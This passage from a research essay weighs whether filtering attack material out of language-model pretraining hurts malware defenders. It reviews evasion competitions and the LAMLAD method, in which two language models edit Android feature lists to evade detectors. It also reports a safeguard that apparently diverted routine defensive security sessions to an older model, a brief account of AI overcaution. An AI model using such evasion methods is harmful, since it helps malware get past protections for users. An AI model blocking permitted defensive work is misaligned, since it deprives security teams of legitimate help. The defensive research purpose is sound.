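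The 2021 competition had six defenses, each of which had to flag fewer than 1% of benign files. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions evaded the best defense. However, the leading contestants each got between 25 and 32 malware samples past all six, and the winners made 196 successful evasions with 600 queries. The 0.2% figure is an average over all contestants' attempts, but a defender has to worry about the most capable attacker.

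The same contestants took the top two places in both tracks in 2021, with Ceschin and Botacin first and Alejandro Mosquera second. CUJO AI says that knowing their own defenses gave them a slight edge as attackers. Skill at attacking may also have helped them build better defenses, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The Braunschweig team won the defense track in 2020 without placing in the top two for attack, so a team doesn't have to be among the best attackers to build the best defense.

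A competition can also use a fixed attack instead of human attackers. In the 2025 Android competition that *DeepTrust* won, the organizers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, supplied attack code that entrants ran on their own detectors. This makes the results easy to compare, but nobody redesigns the attack for each defense. *DeepTrust* beat the next-best entrant by up to 266% under feature-space attacks and by up to 217% when the attack modified real apps. It passes each app through a series of neural networks until one meets a condition for giving the verdict, and its designers say that this disrupts an attacker's step-by-step search for variants that evade detection. Athalye and colleagues found that many defenses that disrupt such a search fail when the attacker uses a different search method, so the competition scores alone can't show whether *DeepTrust* removed the evasive variants or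 only made them harder to find.

Outsiders are useful because they may try changes that the defender overlooked. A hired red team could also be given full access to the detector. The contestants had such access only to the organizers' model in 2020. If a red team succeeds, the defender gets a working example of a weakness. If it fails, how reassuring that is depends on the team's skill. Using outsiders still requires someone who can produce attacks, even if that person doesn't work for the defender.

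### Samples from real incidents

A defender can test a detector without producing attacks by using evasive malware captured in real incidents. Unlike generated samples, captured ones show which changes attackers actually use, and there is no need to check that those changes are feasible.

However, attackers designed those samples to evade the detectors that existed at the time. McFadden and colleagues found that finished variants often fail against a different detector, so a test on stored samples can greatly underestimate what an adaptive attacker would achieve. The collection also lacks any attacks that nobody found.

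Independent laboratories test security products on collected malware. AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2025* (2025) used more than 3,300 recent Android samples and 500 clean apps. The test shows how products handle malware in circulation, but its samples were not adapted to evade each product. It also measures false alarms only roughly, because a product that flagged none of the 500 clean apps could still have a false alarm rate of about 0.6%.

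### Certificates and attacks together

Of these alternatives, only a certificate can show that no attack exists, and only for the changes it covers.

Defenders learn the most by using certificates and attacks together, because a certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound. For the chunk-voting detector of Gibert and colleagues, these bounds were 81.6% and 85.2%, so a stronger attack with changes of the same kind and size could have lowered the measured accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points.

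Attacks are also a good way to catch errors like the one in the faulty version of MalConv, where the software didn't match the proof. A single successful evasion within the certified limits proves that something is wrong.

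## What a language model trained without attack material would lack

Developers filter a language model's pretraining data (the text it first learns from), removing material such as exploit code and hacking tutorials, to make the model less useful to attackers. The argument that this also hurts defenders has three premises:

1. Robust detection needs evasive attacks, in training or in testing.
2. Producing those attacks takes knowledge that the filter removes.
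3. The filtered model is the one that has to produce them.

If all three premises are true, a filtered model can't support robust detection. If any of them is false, that conclusion doesn't follow, though the model might still be worse at other parts of a defender's work.

### Whether robust detection needs evasive attacks

A detector can resist some evasion attacks without having been trained on them. Monotone detectors resist evasion by added content without training on any attacks, and several detectors trained on edited feature lists withstood attacks they had not been trained on.

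The claim that evasion-resistant detection requires the ability to generate attacks is close to true for testing. The Android defense PAD-SMA looked almost impossible to evade until Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed an attack against it, and a certificate can replace such an attack only for the changes it covers. But their attack edited feature lists and produced no malware. A defender therefore needs a way to search for evasions, but only sometimes needs the evasive programs themselves.

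### Generators that have read nothing

The attack generators in the hardening experiments did not learn from text. REPLICANT, AutoRobust and MAB-malware all choose their changes by trial and reward, so removing every hacking tutorial from the internet would not change the variants they produce.

People still had to write these programs, and a language model could help them. How much a filter on the model's training data would reduce that help depends on the task and on how much the filter removes. Nobody has measured this, so the table's entries are only rough judgments.

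| Task | Knowledge it takes | After removing attack tools and tutorials | After removing all security text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among known changes | None from text, if the generator learns by trial | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Keeping an altered program working | File formats, operating systems, programming | Mostly intact | Mostly intact |
| Recognizing a new technique in a captured sample | How earlier malware worked | Partly lost | Mostly lost |
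| Writing new malicious code | Working examples of attacks | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |

Most generators in the research literature require only the knowledge in the first two rows, because they combine existing malware with harmless additions. The claim that filtering removes the necessary knowledge is false for these generators but more plausible for the third row. That row matters a great deal, because the detectors that McFadden and colleagues hardened failed against changes the defender did not know about.

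### A language model as the generator

A language model can also choose the changes itself. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) describes LAMLAD, a generator built from two general-purpose models, a manipulator and an analyzer. The manipulator receives the DREBIN features of a malicious app and adds one feature to make the app look harmless. The analyzer classifies the new list without being told which feature the manipulator added, and explains any malicious verdict. The manipulator then uses the explanation to add another feature or replace its last addition. In the main experiment, this continued until the analyzer classified the app as benign or the manipulator had made ten attempts. The target detector received the list only after this process ended.

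LAMLAD's analyzer has the same role as the substitute detector in REPLICANT, except that it was not trained on labelled apps. The attacker in LAMLAD knows which features the target detector uses, but not its training data, type or weights.

The researchers trained three detectors on 32,000 apps, half of them malicious, then tested attacks using the malware that each detector caught among 8,000 other apps. The table gives the success rates of LAMLAD and two earlier attacks.

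| Attack | Linear detector | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvadeDroid | 81.94% | 79.77% | 85.18% |
| HIV | 91.42% | 90.65% | 93.33% |
| LAMLAD, GPT-4o in both roles | 88.76% | 86.21% | 91.29% |
| LAMLAD, Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles | 97.10% | 96.68% | 97.52% |

LAMLAD needed an average of 2.6 to 4.4 attempts per app, depending on which models filled the two roles. REPLICANT trained its strategy over 25,000 attempts before attacking anything. The two systems' success rates aren't comparable because they attacked different detectors, but the language models could apparently choose useful additions from the start.

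It is hard to tell how good the models' judgment is, because the researchers didn't compare LAMLAD with random additions. Random choice succeeded more than half the time in experiments by McFadden and colleagues, so a large part of LAMLAD's success may not depend on the models' judgment. LAMLAD also edits only feature lists. Because it adds features and never removes any, an app matching the edited list could probably exist, but nobody built one.

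Lan and Nait-Abdesselam then used LAMLAD to harden the detectors. They took 50 evasive lists from each of the four pairings of GPT-4o and Gemini, labelled all 200 as malware and retrained the detectors with them. The attack success rate fell by an average of about 31 percentage points for the linear detector, 33 for the neural network and 40 to 48 for the boosted trees. LAMLAD still succeeded about half the time against the boosted trees and more than 60% of the time against the other two.

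That is a useful gain from 200 examples, but the test was easy. LAMLAD never queries the detector it attacks, so it could not adapt to the retrained detectors. The researchers also didn't try other attacks on those detectors or report how many more false alarms the retraining caused.

### Security knowledge or general reasoning

Filtering would weaken LAMLAD only if its models depend on material that a filter removes. Some of what they use is harmless. At each step, software looks up the features in Android's official developer documentation and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. To measure how much this helps, the researchers tested three language models as malware detectors, with and without the passages.

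| Model | Malware caught, without | Malware caught, with | Benign apps flagged, without | Benign apps flagged, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.80% | 97.35% | 16.78% | 2.43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.43% | 97.83% | 14.10% | 1.78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.98% | 92.43% | 19.93% | 4.38% |

With the documentation, two of the models did about as well as the detectors trained on 32,000 labelled apps. This result is surprisingly strong and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, it suggests the models mainly lacked ordinary facts about Android and could reason from them to a verdict.

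But the models already caught about four fifths of the malware without the documentation, so they must have learned something about malware in pretraining. The documentation may have helped by making that knowledge usable. Learning that a function sends text messages helps much more if you have heard of malware that runs up phone bills. No test separates the two explanations, because all three models are general-purpose and presumably saw plenty of security writing in pretraining. The researchers also didn't run the attack itself without the documentation.

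A filter meant to stop attacks might do more damage to LAMLAD's analyzer than to its manipulator. The manipulator needs to know what harmless apps usually contain, which ordinary text about apps can teach. The analyzer needs to recognize malware, which is a defensive skill.

In another area of cybersecurity, tests of Anthropic's models suggest that a model without specialized training may lag more at exploiting software vulnerabilities than at finding them. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as a general-purpose model that it did not specifically train for cyber tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the more specialized Mythos 5, but turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents the gap in exploitation as deliberate.

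Finding weaknesses seems to have come with general ability, while exploiting them required more than that. Defenders would benefit if the same were true of malware. However, the comparison shows little about filtering, because Anthropic withheld targeted training and does not say that it removed attack material from pretraining. The two models may also differ in many other ways.

### What filters removed in biology and medicine

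The most thorough filtering experiments concern biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter discarded the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

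The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text on the removed topics. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had mostly failed within a few hundred steps.

This durability might inconvenience a defender who wants the missing knowledge, but the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a weakness of filtering that calls for additional safeguards. It also means that a defender could perhaps give a filtered model current malware reports to work from, much as LAMLAD's models worked from Android documentation.

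Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared pairs of models at Anthropic. One model in each pair trained on data that included material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other trained on the same number of documents without it. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

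The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge for a filter to remove. Code is also a poor control for cybersecurity. It survived a weapons filter because weapons documents contain hardly any code, whereas a filter for attack material would have to separate the code to remove from the code to keep.

The tests on unrelated subjects don't show how filtering affects closely related ones. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed the model's ordinary chemistry and biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured this kind of damage with medicine as the removed subject and biology as the most closely related one. It compared filtering alone with the paper's own method, also called DETER, which filters the data and periodically trains the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed text.

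The table covers models with about one billion parameters. The first three columns show how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to test questions, so a higher number means more damage. The last column shows how much medical text a model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | General questions | Biology | Medicine | Tokens to recover |
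|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Removing individual tokens | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Removing medical documents from a language model's training data reduced its knowledge of biology about a third as much as its knowledge of medicine, and barely affected its general knowledge. In cybersecurity, the knowledge most closely related to attack is defense. Filtering out attack material could therefore weaken a model in the skills that malware analysts need without lowering its scores on tests of general ability.

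The two studies differ widely on how durable filtering is, but they measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted medical prose well, and one of their filtered models caught up after 100,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific hazardous knowledge, and their filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of further training. Likewise, a filtered model fine-tuned on security text might soon write fluently about malware but still lack important facts.

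The biology results probably overstate how much a cybersecurity filter would remove. A biology filter can remove specialized facts that appear in few other places, but attacks on software depend heavily on knowledge of programming and operating systems, which a useful model has to learn anyway. A cybersecurity filter would therefore probably hinder both attackers and defenders less than the biology results suggest.

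### Recognizing what the filter removed

The best evidence that filtering can harm detection comes from research on toxic language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text after removing toxic documents at various thresholds. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text. Stricter filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it.

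Having less training data can't explain this by itself. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, gave the best recognition on every dataset. Filters that removed low-quality text also improved recognition, even when they discarded more than half of the data.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and mixed in posts from 4chan, a forum known for unrestricted discussion, up to 25% of the data. Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose. The models' internal activity also separated toxic from harmless text more clearly, which suggests they had formed a better concept of toxicity.

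These findings apply most directly to a language model that judges the kind of text its developers removed from its pretraining data, such as an analyst's assistant that reads scripts, commands and attack reports. They apply less directly to a detector like DREBIN, which learns from labelled programs and has no pretraining to filter.

The toxicity filter's effect persisted after fine-tuning on the recognition task. This is worrying for assistants, because training a filtered model on labelled malware might likewise fail to make up for what it missed in pretraining. But examples of toxicity are hard to replace because toxicity is largely a matter of how people write. A malware verdict depends more on what a program does, and LAMLAD's analyzer could learn much of that from developer documentation. Both toxicity studies also used small models, and a larger one might need fewer examples.

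### Whether the filtered model has to produce the attacks

Even if filtering its training data made a language model useless at generating attacks, defenders could still generate them another way. The detector, the attack generator and the analyst's assistant are different kinds of system and can be separate.

The detector is usually a small classifier, because it has to check every file or message quickly. The generator runs in a laboratory before each update. A language model fits most naturally as the assistant, where it can summarize alarms, explain verdicts and help write the software that connects the other components.

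In the toy example, the generator would report that malware with the common library and the help files evades detection. The assistant would then need to notice that harmless features are cancelling out malicious ones, and suggest changing their weights. To do this, it would need to understand linear models but wouldn't need to know how to write ransomware.

Defenders can also use specialized language models alongside a filtered one. *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025) describes a model for analyzing security text, trained on material that includes analysts' conversations and technical questions and answers. Its developers also filtered their data, but to remove text that had little to do with security. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a way to turn public records of software vulnerabilities into training tasks for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The resulting model, OpenAegis, solved 58.1%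 of the tasks in CyberGym, a vulnerability benchmark, on the first attempt with a one-hour time limit.

Neither model is an evasion generator, but both show that developers can add security skills to a separate system. Attackers could also use the CyberFactory method, so filtering the training data of one general-purpose model would not keep those skills from them.

The division of labor works less well when the defender needs to extend the capability set. A human analyst or a specialized model then has to work out what is new about a captured sample and describe the change precisely enough for the generator to use. A small security team may have neither, in which case the filtered assistant might be the only system available and the premise would be true.

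### Restricting access instead of filtering

A laboratory can also leave attack knowledge in a model and restrict who can use the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only a small set of vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offers the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organizations through its verification programs. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.1 and on the more widely used Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

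SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 blocks other users' requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. According to ITPro, Anthropic also experimented with ways to selectively reduce Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training.

Defenders who pass the vetting are better off with restricted access than with filtering, because they keep a model that can produce and analyze attacks. The drawbacks fall on everyone else. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Claude Fable 5 had automatically passed his routine detection and incident response work to an older model, Opus 4.8. This was one researcher's initial experience, but if it is typical, the safeguard is triggered by the subject of security and not only by signs of an attack.

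Anthropic says that Fable 5 hands over fewer than 5% of sessions in this way. That figure covers all users, so it gives little indication of how often security teams' sessions are handed over. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the safeguard diverted all of that work, the overall rate could still be well below 5%.

Access controls also work only while the developer controls the model. Once an open-weight model is public, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. Filtering the training data still offers some protection, because the knowledge was never in the model. The case for filtering is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for models that run only on the developer's servers.

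*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on documents about that subject, most of what it learns goes into the module. The developer can then switch the module on for vetted users and off for others, or delete it before releasing the model.

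The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module switched off, the model predicted text on that subject about as poorly as a model trained on filtered data. GRAM needed one training run, while filtering needed five to produce the same range of models.

Filtering did much worse when the researchers labelled only half of the training data and treated the rest as harmless. On the subjects they had tried to remove, the filtered models matched an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. Models trained with GRAM matched one that had completed only 60%, so GRAM removed more. A cybersecurity filter would probably face a similar problem, because attack material is scattered through code collections, forums and news reports, and much of it has no clear label.

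### The missing experiment

The study by Roland and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of filtering on cybersecurity data. But they withheld research papers on security, which presumably include many about defense, and measured only how well the models predicted such papers. They did not ask any model to recognize malware or help harden a detector. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a harmful capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. No published experiment appears to have compared filtered and unfiltered models on detection or hardening.

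Such an experiment could combine methods that already exist.

1. Pretrain three models that differ only in their data. One sees everything, one sees no attack tools or tutorials, and one sees no security text at all. Replace the removed documents with others, so that all three see the same amount of text.
2. Have each model label the same programs from their feature lists and sandbox reports, with and without reference material in the prompt. Compare how much malware each catches at the same low false alarm rate.
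3. Have each model propose evasive variants from a fixed capability set. Use equal numbers of variants to harden identical copies of one detector. Harden two more copies with variants from random choice and from a generator that learns by trial and reward.
4. Give each model reports on a few captured samples and ask it to suggest additions to the capability set. Harden further copies with variants that use those additions.
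5. Have a separate team attack every hardened detector with realizable attacks that none of the models has seen, and adapt the attacks to each detector. Compare attack success rates and false alarms.

The random variants matter because a model's suggestions might work no better than chance. Equal numbers of variants would prevent a model from looking better just because it produced more.

If the filtered models labelled programs less accurately but hardened detectors equally well, filtering would mainly harm models that assist analysts. If reference material closed the gap, defenders could supply it. If only the unfiltered model's variants worked better than random ones, language-model generators would depend on the removed material, and defenders using filtered models would need a separate generator. The fourth step tests the task that filtering seems most likely to damage.

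The main practical difficulty is model size. Even without filtering, the models Chen and colleagues tested did barely better than guessing on hazardous questions, and models that weak would probably fail at all of these tasks. LAMLAD's results came from far larger commercial models, which few research groups could afford to pretrain even once. GRAM could reduce the cost, since one training run would produce a model whose security module can be switched on or off, but researchers would have to check that switching it off has the same effect on these tasks as filtering.
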